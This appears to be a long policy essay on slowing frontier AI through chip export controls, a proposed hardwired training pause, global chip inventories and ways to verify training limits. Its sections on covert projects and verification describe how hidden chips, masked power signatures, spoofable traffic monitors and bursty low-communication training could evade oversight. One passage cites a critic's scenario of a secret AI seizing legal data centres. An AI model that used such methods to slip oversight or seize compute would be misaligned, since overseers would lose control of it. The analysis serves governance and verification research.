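The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its EUV lithography machines to China, and it now also requires licences for the more advanced machines of the previous generation. Japan, which makes other essential chipmaking equipment, has adopted similar controls. These controls stay effective longer than a ban on chips because an EUV machine, which fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, is much harder to smuggle than a chip that fits in a suitcase.

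SMIC still makes 7-nanometre chips with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, which is slow and wastes many chips. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* cites a 2024 report that SMIC could reach 5 nanometres this way. So the lithography controls haven't stopped China from making AI chips, but they have kept its output to a small fraction of Nvidia's.

China can retaliate because it refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and other parts of precision machinery. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it announced that foreign companies would need Chinese permission to export goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. This copied the American method of controlling foreign-made goods. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to a one-year truce on tariffs and rare earths. *Drawing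 The Geopolitical Boundaries Around AI* (Sehgal and Harrison, 2025) notes that the truce left the American chip controls in place.

A strict Chinese embargo on rare earths could disrupt the supply of chipmaking machines to every country, so it could slow AI worldwide in a way that American chip controls don't. It would also hurt makers of cars, wind turbines and weapons, which makes it a clumsy way to delay AGI.

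### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI's median estimate for China, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, is very uncertain.

The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. At $34,000 each, that sum would buy about 140,000 H100s, about a fifth of the median estimate. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports linking him to a former Megaspeed executive.

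Large buyers like Megaspeed show why officials now ask about a buyer's customers as well as its shipments. If a company installs its chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer, customs officers there will find none of the chips missing.

### How far behind China is

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Epoch AI has put the lag for open-weight models at about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute has put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

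These figures probably understate the American lead. Epoch AI dates a model by its public release, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the lead to allow for this.

The Institute for Progress has estimated how long the lag would be if it depended only on compute. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. The lead is then

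ln(16)/ln(12) = 1.12 years, or 13.4 months

The institute thinks Chinese companies recover about six and a half months of this by distillation. They also catch up by buying training data once it is a few months old and cheaper, reading published research, and perhaps stealing secrets. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the cycling technique of riding close behind another rider to save energy.

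It's much harder to say how much of the lag the export controls caused, because nobody can observe how China would have done with free access to Nvidia's chips after 2022. A seven-month lag could mean that the controls delayed China by many months and it made up most of that time by following the American leaders. It could also mean that the controls did little and China was behind for other reasons, such as American companies' greater funding and earlier start on large language models.

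Under the formula, each halving of China's compute adds ln(2)/ln(12) years, or a little over three months, to its lag. Even very effective controls would therefore produce a gap of months, so a short lag doesn't prove that they have failed. The evidence that the controls reduced China's hardware is much stronger than the evidence about their effect on its models, because SMIC would surely have bought EUV machines if ASML could have sold them.

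The next year may show how much distillation helps Chinese developers. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers can collect by 90% to 99%. If that is true and Chinese developers don't fall further behind, distillation probably mattered less than the institute thinks. But Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards, and Chinese developers can still learn from the code that American models write.

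### Slowing a rival and slowing everyone

Chip controls do much more to delay a rival's AI than to delay AGI everywhere. In 2026, chip factories could not keep up with demand, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). So when Nvidia can't sell a chip to China, it can sell it to an American company instead. The world then has just as many chips, and the leading developers get more of them.

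The direct effect on the date of AGI is probably small. The US has about 72% of the compute supplied since 2022, and China has about 10%. If all of China's share had gone to American companies, they would have had 14% more compute, which by the same formula would have moved the frontier forward by less than three weeks.

The indirect effects could be larger. Controls give China a reason to build a complete chip industry of its own, which would leave the US and its allies less able to limit the world's chip supply later. They can also make each government more determined to reach AGI first. If American leaders treat a longer lead as a reason to keep developing AGI, controls on China will have sped up its arrival slightly without improving safety.

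The same controls could support an American slowdown, because a country with a longer lead can give up some of it and still be ahead. Fist and colleagues want to extend the lead for this reason and to give the US more leverage in negotiations. Amodei's plan for pacing AI development also includes strict limits on chip exports, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*.

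This table applies the formula to some simple cases. It leaves out drafting. The lower rows assume that enforcement removes two-fifths of China's compute, about the share the Institute for Progress attributes to renting and smuggling.

| Case | American advantage in compute | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 16-fold | 13 months |
| American companies give up half their compute | 8-fold | 10 months |
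| China loses its rented and smuggled chips | 27-fold | 16 months |
| Both | 13-fold | 12.5 months |

American companies could give up half their compute and lose only about three months of their lead, and full enforcement against China would win most of that back. ChinaTalk therefore thinks the US could slow down through its own regulation without losing the lead. It also notes that if American companies held back their new models for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

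Chip controls could help the US keep its lead during a modest slowdown, but not during a long stop. If the US froze its companies' compute and Chinese compute grew 2.6-fold a year, China would close a 16-fold gap in 2.9 years. Fully enforced chip controls might extend that to 3.4 years, after which the US would have to let its companies' compute grow again or reach an agreement with China.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that without a clear path to superintelligence, strict controls needlessly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The essay relied on evidence, as of February, that AI progress had plateaued. That now looks wrong, because Fist and colleagues report that AI capabilities are doubling every seven months in software and every five months in cybersecurity.

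### The hardwired pause

Twenty-six researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed what they call a "hardwired" pause in early October 2026. It would use the chip supply to stop frontier AI training in every country for about ten years. Three of the researchers, all Berkeley professors, described the plan in Mint.

The US and China would first agree to pause, provided each could verify the other's compliance. Chipmakers would stop producing chips capable of training frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead. Governments would register the existing training chips, check that nobody was using them to train, and retire them as the new chips became available. Scientists could still train models on some chips in internationally supervised "preserves".

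*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also wants to halt the production of AI chips. The hardwired pause would restrict the public and businesses less than a production halt would, because people could keep using today's AI and companies could keep building data centres for it. It would also partly solve the overhang problem, because the stock of training chips would shrink during the pause and developers would have no stockpile of new ones at the end.

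### How a chip can run a model but not train one

During inference, data passes through the model in one direction and the weights stay the same. Training also requires the chip to work backwards from each error and change the weights. Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that an inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs. But training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so a flexible inference chip might still do some training, slowly.

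A safer design builds one model's weights permanently into the silicon. The company Taalas already makes such a chip, the HC1, which can run only Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model. Taalas claims that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. The HC1 draws about 200 watts and needs no high-bandwidth memory. AMD bought Taalas in August 2026.

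The HC1 stores 8 billion parameters on 815 square millimetres of silicon, about as large as a single chip can be. At the same density, a model with 600 billion parameters would need 75 chips. The chip is made with TSMC's 6-nanometre process, which is not far ahead of what SMIC can do, so China might be able to make similar chips itself.

Few companies want a chip that runs only one model when a better model appears every few months. Mint argues that a pause would solve this problem because the approved models would stay current for years. However, if somebody finds a jailbreak as worrying as the one in Fable 5, the developer can add filters around the model but can't retrain it, because it is built into the silicon.

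### Could anyone cheat?

The paper's argument depends on how much hardware a cheat would need. William Fithian, another of its authors, tells Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. A cheat who wanted to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince everyone that the chips were being used for something else.

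Most existing chips should be easy to trace, since their owners have purchase records and claim tax deductions for them. David Krueger, a co-author who teaches at the University of Montreal, says governments could find and control more than 99.9% of them (Krueger 2026, *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, which argues that Congress should adopt a pause). If there are 20 million chips and governments miss 0.1%, cheats would have 20,000. They would need 20 to 30 months to match the Astra run if their chips were as good as OpenAI's. If governments miss 1%, they would need two or three months.

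Those figures assume that one organisation controls all the missing chips, which is unlikely unless a government hid them deliberately. China is the obvious concern. Fithian says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI, but Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million during that year. Either way, China would have to hide only a small part of its stock.

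### Could the pause last ten years?

Mint says the pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that governments can enforce a pause as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The threshold may be higher if the owner hides the chips.

Suppose that Astra took the equivalent of 100,000 H100s for five months, and that a dangerous model would take k times as much compute today. If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, 10,000 hidden H100s could train that model in the same five months after

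t = ln(10k)/ln(a) years

| Compute for a dangerous model | Efficiency gain of 1.6-fold a year | 3-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Astra | 4.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10 times Astra | 9.8 years | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 100 times Astra | 14.7 years | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

These times would be longer if they accounted for OpenAI's chips being faster than H100s, and shorter if a cheat trained for more than five months. If efficiency tripled every year, the pause would last ten years only if the dangerous model needed nearly 6,000 times as much compute as Astra. A ten-year pause is therefore plausible if efficiency improves slowly or dangerous AI is still far off, and unlikely otherwise.

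The pause might slow these gains, because researchers would have far fewer chips for testing new training methods. But the approved models could help with the research, and the supply of chips to run them would keep growing.

### Objections to the plan

*Beyond Training* explains that developers can make up for less training with more inference. Under a hardwired pause, the world would stop training better models but keep adding hardware to run existing ones. People might reach some dangerous capabilities through this extra inference without breaking any rule.

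Inference chips could also do part of the work of reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer trains a model on one of every ten attempts it generates. Generating the ten attempts takes about 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, and training on the one kept takes about 6, so inference is more than three-quarters of the work. A chip with fixed weights can't help much, because the model generating the attempts changes throughout training. A programmable chip could, so preventing this use would depend on the lock that limits the chip to approved models.

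The paper lists several weaknesses in its own proposal: governments would have to watch chip factories strictly, leaders in Washington and Beijing might lose patience, and companies with approved models could become monopolists unless regulators stopped them. Fithian adds that the tools for checking the old chips aren't ready and would have to work for years, until inference-only chips replaced the old stock.

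The plan also depends on both governments wanting it. Holliday says the US could pause alone for a while to encourage China, but the plan's figure of ten years assumes that both countries take part. Amodei calls a pause infeasible, and nobody has yet persuaded either government to try one.

The US could take a smaller step without any agreement by letting Nvidia sell inference-only chips to China while still blocking chips that can train AI models. Krueger argues that inference-only chips couldn't advance the frontier even if somebody stole or smuggled them. American officials who want to slow AGI everywhere might accept such sales, but those who want to keep China's economy and army behind would probably refuse, for the same reason that many of them opposed selling the H20.

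## Finding and counting existing chips

Controls on factories and exports affect only chips that have not yet been delivered. To limit the use of the millions already installed, a government needs an inventory that records how many exist, who owns them and where they are. Officials cannot easily tell whether a chip missing from the inventory has been scrapped or is being used in a secret training run.

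### Eight ways to look for chips

An inventory would have to combine several methods, because each one misses chips that another might catch. The costs in this table are rough rankings, not prices.

| Method | What it finds | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations by owners | Chips whose owners are honest or fear discovery | Low | A law could require them within months |
| Sales and factory records | Gaps between chips made and chips declared | Low | Most records exist, but smugglers' customers aren't in them |
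| Electricity use | Large sites on the public grid | Low | Utilities already meter big customers |
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Moderate | Available now |
| Intelligence | Secret purchases and smaller hidden sites | High | Agencies exist but need new methods |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects, from the inside | Low | Needs legal protection for those who talk |
| Inspection on demand | What is inside a suspicious building | High, including the risk to company secrets | Needs a law at home and an agreement abroad |
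| Location reports from chips | Chips that leave their declared site | Low per chip once the feature exists | Not yet in general use |

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint US-Chinese system, starts with declarations. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of Plan A, describes its registration rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Chip factories, their customers and the data centres that house the chips would register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Alexander guesses that the rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. An owner who plans to cheat will lie in the declaration, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting can't replace checks by outsiders.

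Officials can check declarations against sales and factory records. They subtract the chips scrapped and the chips declared from the number made, then look for the rest. The records have to be very accurate, because a 1% error could hide enough chips for a large secret project. Alexander says that in January 2026 the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to run bank-style identity checks on their customers, as part of its plan to sell some chips to China. The Institute for Progress wants the Bureau of Industry and Security to keep tracking where American chips go.

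Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. A site with its own generators wouldn't show up in a utility's records, but satellites could still spot a large one. The same paper found that the computing AI supercomputers get from each watt was increasing by 34% a year. If that continues, the largest site that satellites can't spot, which can hold about 10,000 H100s today, could hold the equivalent of more than 40,000 in five years.

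Finding smaller sites depends mostly on spies and informers. The Institute for Progress recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without another country's cooperation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants legal protection for employees who can confirm or contradict what their employers claim. Suppose 500 people know about a secret project and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it in a given year. The probability that at least one of them reports it is 39% in the first year and 99% within ten years. This assumes that people decide independently, but in a military programme under a harsh government they might all be too frightened to report it.

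Inspectors can check a declared data centre by sampling its chips instead of looking at every one. If 1.5% of the chips on the owner's list are missing, a random check of 200 serial numbers will reveal at least one gap about 95% of the time (1 − 0.985^200). If only 0.1% are missing, reaching the same confidence takes about 3,000 checks. Sampling is therefore an easy way to catch an owner who has moved chips out of a declared site, but it can't find undeclared sites, so inspectors would also need the right to visit suspicious places at short notice.

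A chip can also prove roughly where it is. A trusted computer at a known place sends it a message, the chip replies using a secret key stored inside it, and the computer times the exchange. No signal travels faster than 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several such computers in different places can narrow the area down. A disconnected chip can't reply, but inspectors could then visit its last known address.

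CNAS recommends location checks to keep scarce chips away from unauthorised users, and the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require has the same purpose. But the bill covers only exported chips, and most AI chips are in the US, so it would be a poor basis for a world inventory.

Officials can compare data from declarations, sales records, meter readings and satellite images, and from inspections once inspectors can get into a building. They would have to judge how much spies and whistleblowers would add, because nobody can count the secret projects these sources have missed.

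### How complete an inventory could be

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US and China could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Most chips are in data centres the size of small cities, and the two governments could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander thinks this would be only slightly harder than controlling the supply of new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are much less hopeful about finding hidden chips.

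The AI Futures Project explains its reasoning in a supplement on covert projects, which assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both China and the US carry out their plans competently. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of the project's *Additional research for Plan A*, China could then hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.75% of the 200 million that the project expects the world to have at the start of 2029. The range is an 80% confidence interval, so the project thinks there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that the hidden share would be larger than 1.4%. The figure of 98.5% therefore looks cautious on the project's own assumptions.

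These percentages come from a model of how well two governments would perform in a situation that has never arisen. The project's team says it had different intuitions about covert projects and still has "substantial uncertainty". A government that prepared for three years instead of one could presumably hide more.

Smuggling estimates give a rough check on how many chips an inventory might miss. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. That would be 3.3% of a world stock of 20 million, more than twice the expected loss under Plan A. The Chinese government could probably find many of those chips if it wanted to, but the US couldn't rely on sales records to confirm that it had declared them all. An inventory would need a lot of help from the other methods to cover 98.5% of chips.

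Krueger puts the share of chips that governments could find and control even higher, at more than 99.9%. Although the percentages are close, the AI Futures Project's estimate would leave 15 times as many chips hidden as his.

Appendix D of MIRI's draft treaty describes several ways to locate chips and bring them under monitoring. Inspectors would have a harder task than under Plan A, because the treaty covers any group of more than 16 H100s. A thousand hidden H100s could break the treaty's training limit within a month, but they would be only 0.005% of a stock of 20 million. No inventory is likely to be complete enough to rule out such a small gap, so MIRI has to rely on the safety margin in its limit.

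### What the missing chips could do

If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and an inventory misses 1.5% of them, 300,000 are unaccounted for. At 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, they have a combined speed of 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP per second. They could perform 10^26 FLOP in

10^26 / (1.5 × 10^20) = 670,000 seconds, or about eight days

Working together, 300,000 chips would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than two hours. They would have to be in one place or connected by fast links. In one place, they would draw at least 300 megawatts, as much as Colossus did in 2025. Several owners with a few thousand chips each would be much less dangerous than one government with all 300,000.

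The true stock is probably well above 20 million by now. If Stanford HAI's count of 17.1 million kept growing at the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would reach about 44 million after one year, and 1.5% of that is nearly 670,000. Outsiders have to estimate even the largest companies' holdings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers only five AI developers and gives their compute as simulated estimates with 90% intervals.

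This growth is a good reason to start early. If there were 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, a count that missed 1.5% of them would leave out 3 million, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than a day.

### Would a covert project take a decade?

A secret project with hundreds of thousands of chips could probably match today's best models within months, but Plan A estimates that it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. In the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the deal takes full effect in 2030, about a year before unrestrained companies would have built superintelligence. A reader worked out that in the branch where China cheats, its covert project matches top human experts in about 2043 and reaches superintelligence in about 2044. The reader asked why the project would need more than ten years to do what the companies would have done in about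 one.

One of the authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project would have very little. In that branch, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world has around 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research. Researchers need compute for experiments as well as for the final training run, so a shortage slows down every step. According to another reply, made on the authors' behalf in a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal.

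The more strongly research speed depends on compute, the longer the delay would last. If speed is proportional to compute raised to a power λ, and the leading companies were one year from decisive AI when the deal began, a project with 1/F of their compute would need F^λ years. The table shows the result for several values.

| λ | 10 times less compute | 30 times less | 100 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
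| 1 (half the compute, half the speed) | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
| 0.7 | 5 years | 11 years | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 3 years | 5.5 years | 10 years |
| 0.3 | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |

With 30 times less compute, the decade requires λ to be about 0.7 or more. That is possible, but it would mean clever researchers can do little to make up for a shortage of chips. The table also assumes that the covert project gets no outside help, which is unlikely under Plan A. Companies would have to publish their research, so a covert project could read about better algorithms.

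More efficient algorithms could greatly shorten the wait. If efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, a 30-fold shortage of compute for the final training run disappears after ln(30)/ln(*a*) years. That is 7.2 years at 1.6-fold a year, 3.1 years at 3-fold and 1.9 years at 6-fold. The shortage would last ten years only if efficiency improved by less than 1.41-fold a year, which is slower than any of the estimates of recent progress.

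Plan A would hold back research on algorithms while letting companies add chips, on the grounds that algorithms spread to covert projects and compute doesn't. One critic in the discussion of *AI 2040* doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than half. If they halved a threefold yearly rate, algorithmic efficiency would still rise 1.7-fold a year, and the 30-fold shortage would last about six years.

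A new kind of AI that needed far less compute would make hidden chips a bigger problem. Another reader points out that, by one estimate, a human brain does about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of one H100. On that estimate, 1.5 million hidden H100s could match the raw computing power of 1.5 million brains. A reply on the authors' behalf says that sudden breakthroughs that need much less compute than frontier AI have been rare. People have also long tried and failed to copy the brain's design. This argument is reasonable for the next few years but weaker over a decade or more.

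The authors' case also gets stronger over time, because hidden chips wear out and a covert project couldn't easily replace them. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, only about a tenth would still work after ten years. The chance of discovery also builds up. If inspectors and spies had a 20% chance each year of finding the project, it would have only about an 11% chance of staying secret for a decade. The authors' best guess is a 10% chance that a covert project would match top human experts undetected before 2040. They think it more likely, at about 50%, that the deal would have collapsed or badly weakened by then.

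Whether a covert project becomes decisive also depends on what everyone else has. Legal AI keeps improving under Plan A, so a cheat would have to overtake systems that are already very capable, whereas the same hidden chips could give their owner an advantage much sooner under a complete shutdown. But a critic notes that a cheat under Plan A could use a slightly smarter secret AI to seize some of the enormous legal data centres and use their chips. There would be much less to seize if most chips and robots had been dismantled.

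On these figures, three to seven years is a safer planning assumption than ten, unless governments greatly slow algorithmic progress. The paper says covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI had started to automate AI research, because a cheat would have less left to do.

### Would a chip register lead to surveillance of ordinary computing?

Many critics of Plan A said that tracking every AI chip would create a global surveillance state. Alexander replies that the rules resemble American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, keep secure stores and submit to inspections, and a database records each sale to a patient. Doctors and patients find these controls very annoying and sometimes face shortages, but the controls haven't made the US a dictatorship. He expects the rules to move the chip industry from about the 50th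 percentile of American industries for regulatory burden to about the 95th, a guess that combines his own estimate with those of a chip expert and an AI model.

The comparison with controlled medicines is more useful for judging how a chip register would affect people's freedom than for judging how complete it would be. A medicine register can be useful even though people still divert plenty of controlled medicines to illegal buyers, but similar diversion of chips could defeat the main purpose of a chip register.

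Phones and laptops would not need a licence, because Plan A covers specialised chips that cost about $40,000 each. Alexander cites Plan A's estimate that anyone cheating would have to link 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. No government could do that secretly. The largest successful training run across distant machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, Plan A would tax or cap them, or have manufacturers redesign their chips so they couldn't train AI.

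*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a more serious objection about what happens after the chips are counted. Plan A would move nearly all AI chips to sites where governments could monitor them and read the data passing through. If most business, engineering and politics eventually relies on AI, governments could read almost everything. The plan promises that some services would store no user data, but the essay calculates that the full guarantee would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents out of a possible 100 billion, or one in a million. It adds that a government could quietly drop the privacy protections while continuing to monitor the chips.

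One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or governments raced ahead without a deal. He also conceded that the plan would still work if a much larger share of AI use were private. This suggests that governments could count chips without reading what people do with them. An inventory needs each chip's serial number, owner and address, but not its users' conversations. A law could limit the inventory to those facts, though it couldn't guarantee that a later government would respect the limit.

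The longer a delay lasts, the harder better algorithms will make it to leave ordinary computers unmonitored. If a given model takes 5% of the world's consumer devices to train today and efficiency triples every year, it will take 0.06% of them in four years. Alexander admits that once a laboratory's worth of hardware can train a dangerous AI, neither side can be sure that the other is keeping the deal. Governments would then have to watch far more computers or give up the limit.

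## Checking what the chips are used for

A list of chips shows where they are, but the same chip can run an existing model for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon. To enforce a cap on training, inspectors have to tell permitted inference from forbidden training. The chips' owner will want them to do this without seeing the owner's model weights, customers' conversations or, at a military site, the government's secrets.

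*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must check both that the chips did the work their owner declares and that they did no other work. It proposes six layers of checks: security features built into chips, taps on network cables, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying.

If each of the six layers independently had a 50% chance of catching a cheat, all six together would catch 98% of cheats, and the three that rely on people would catch 88%. Real layers are less independent. For example, a project run by a few loyal officials could get through interviews and avoid whistleblowers because so few people are involved and they are loyal.

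### Inspectors on site

Inspectors could start work before any new technology is ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think inspectors could immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) would also send inspectors to the developers to interview staff, audit training records and perhaps review code.

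An inspector visiting a building can see which machines are in it but not what they have computed. Wasil and colleagues therefore think that inspectors could probably detect a forbidden training run only if the chips logged their own activity.

Employees know what the chips are used for, and governments can pay them to report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in 2016 to settle a misconduct case, and the SEC later awarded $83 million to the three people who had reported it. A government determined to cheat could stop its staff from contacting inspectors, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews.

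Scher and Thiergart stress that giving inspectors access can often substitute for technology. If a country let foreign inspectors read its developers' code, checking how it uses its chips would require far fewer sophisticated devices. Most of the methods below exist because rival governments are unlikely to allow that.

### Power meters and limits on network links

During training, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate together and then exchange results, so a site's power use can rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models this rhythm at about one cycle a second and assumes that inference has no such rhythm. Inspectors would check whether a site's meter readings fit its declared work. Power meters are cheap, but their readings would provide only clues because an operator could mask the rhythm.

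Network traffic differs much more between training and inference. A large training run uses many copies of a model, and after each step the copies must exchange gradients, the corrections each has computed for the weights. Copies that only answer questions do not need to communicate with one another. Inspectors could therefore cap the traffic between groups of chips at a level high enough for inference but far too low for training.

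*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates how much more data chips would need to exchange to train DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, than to run it. Each training step would require a group of chips to both send and receive about 1.34 terabytes. At ten seconds a step, that is roughly 260 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips running the finished model would need only about 1.4 megabytes a second, nearly 200,000 times less.

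They then tested the idea on two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Each second, training moved 1 to 3 gigabytes between the machines, and answering text questions moved about 10 kilobytes. Image generation came closest to the proposed cap of 1 megabyte a second, with peaks of 700 kilobytes. The researchers tried DiLoCo, a training method in which the machines work separately and exchange results only occasionally, here every 500 steps. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which the monitor easily detected.

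A hard cap on the rate of data exchange would slow training as well as raise an alarm. At 1 megabyte a second, a 1.34-terabyte exchange takes fifteen and a half days. If the machines exchanged results after every 500 ten-second steps, they would work for 83 minutes and then wait more than two weeks, making training about 270 times slower. Methods that exchange less data would reduce that figure, but nobody knows how much researchers can improve them.

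The cap would also slow down honest owners, who have to load a model before using it. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 would take nearly eight days to load through a link of 1 megabyte a second. Inspectors would need a supervised way to load approved models faster.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also call their own version "trivially spoofable", because the monitoring software runs on the owner's machines. To rely on it, inspectors would need tamper-resistant equipment outside the owner's control. A deeper problem, raised in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, is that a traffic cap might barely slow reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference.

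Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes combining traffic caps with a device that sends each request to a randomly chosen group of chips. Owners would find it harder to spread a training run across the groups because they couldn't choose which group did which work. Nobody would have to read the traffic or repeat the work, which should make the design easier for owners to accept, but the description comes from a company with a product to sell.

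### Taps that record without revealing

A network tap copies everything that passes through a cable. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, explains how inspectors could use taps without reading the owner's data:

1. A splitter copies the light in the fibre-optic cable that connects a group of chips to the outside world.
2. The tap turns the data into hashes. A hash is a short string of digits that acts as a fingerprint. Changing any part of the data changes the hash, and nobody can work out the data from the hash.
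3. Only the hashes leave the site. The owner and the inspectors both store them, and the owner keeps the data.
4. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the owner must put the matching data into a sealed set of computers on the site.
5. Those computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the declared work and compare the results.
6. The inspectors receive a verdict and nothing else.

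An owner who can't produce data that matches a hash fails the inspection immediately. If repeating the work gives a different result, the inspectors have to investigate, because the owner may have lied or a machine may have made an error.

Cheating is risky because the owner commits to a record before knowing which parts the inspectors will choose to check. Inspectors can also re-examine old records with better software, so they could later detect cheating that they first missed.

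*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for network taps on every data cable in and out of a data centre. The equipment also standardises details of each packet, such as its timing, that somebody could use to hide a message. Taps are an old technology, but using them against a hostile government is new. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, monitors its network in Frankfurt with 60 of them.

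### How many jobs inspectors need to repeat

Repeating a job is a good test only if an honestly reported job gives the same answer both times. AI chips round their results at every step, so doing the same additions in a different order can change the last digits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that Nvidia chips can reproduce an answer exactly, with no loss of speed, if the owner has recorded the necessary details, including the exact weights and how many requests the chips processed at once. The software must also avoid floating-point atomics, operations whose order can vary from run to run.

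If a share p of the owner's records is false and inspectors check k records at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The next table applies this formula to a data centre that does 10 million jobs a day.

| False records | 1,000 checks (0.01% of jobs) | 10,000 checks (0.1%) | 100,000 checks (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
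| 0.1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

The chance of finding a false record depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. If the same share of records is false, a site ten times as large needs no more checks to give the same chance of finding one. Inspectors also have time to find one, because a large training run usually takes months. If 0.01% of the records are false, 1,000 checks a day have only a 9.5% chance of finding one on the first day, but a 95% chance within a month.

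Cankaya expects inspectors' computers to screen millions of jobs a day, so even a tiny rate of honest errors would cause false alarms. At 1 million jobs a day, if hardware faults made one legitimate job in a million impossible to reproduce, there would be about one false alarm a day. He wants engineers to test the system until they know its usual faults. Governments would also have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch and decide whether it was an error or cheating.

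### A worked case: freezing the model

Reproducing an answer shows that the owner's record is true, but inspectors still need to know that the recorded program was inference and not disguised training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* offers a test that doesn't require them to read the program. The test relies on the fact that inference, unlike frontier training, breaks up into small, separate jobs.

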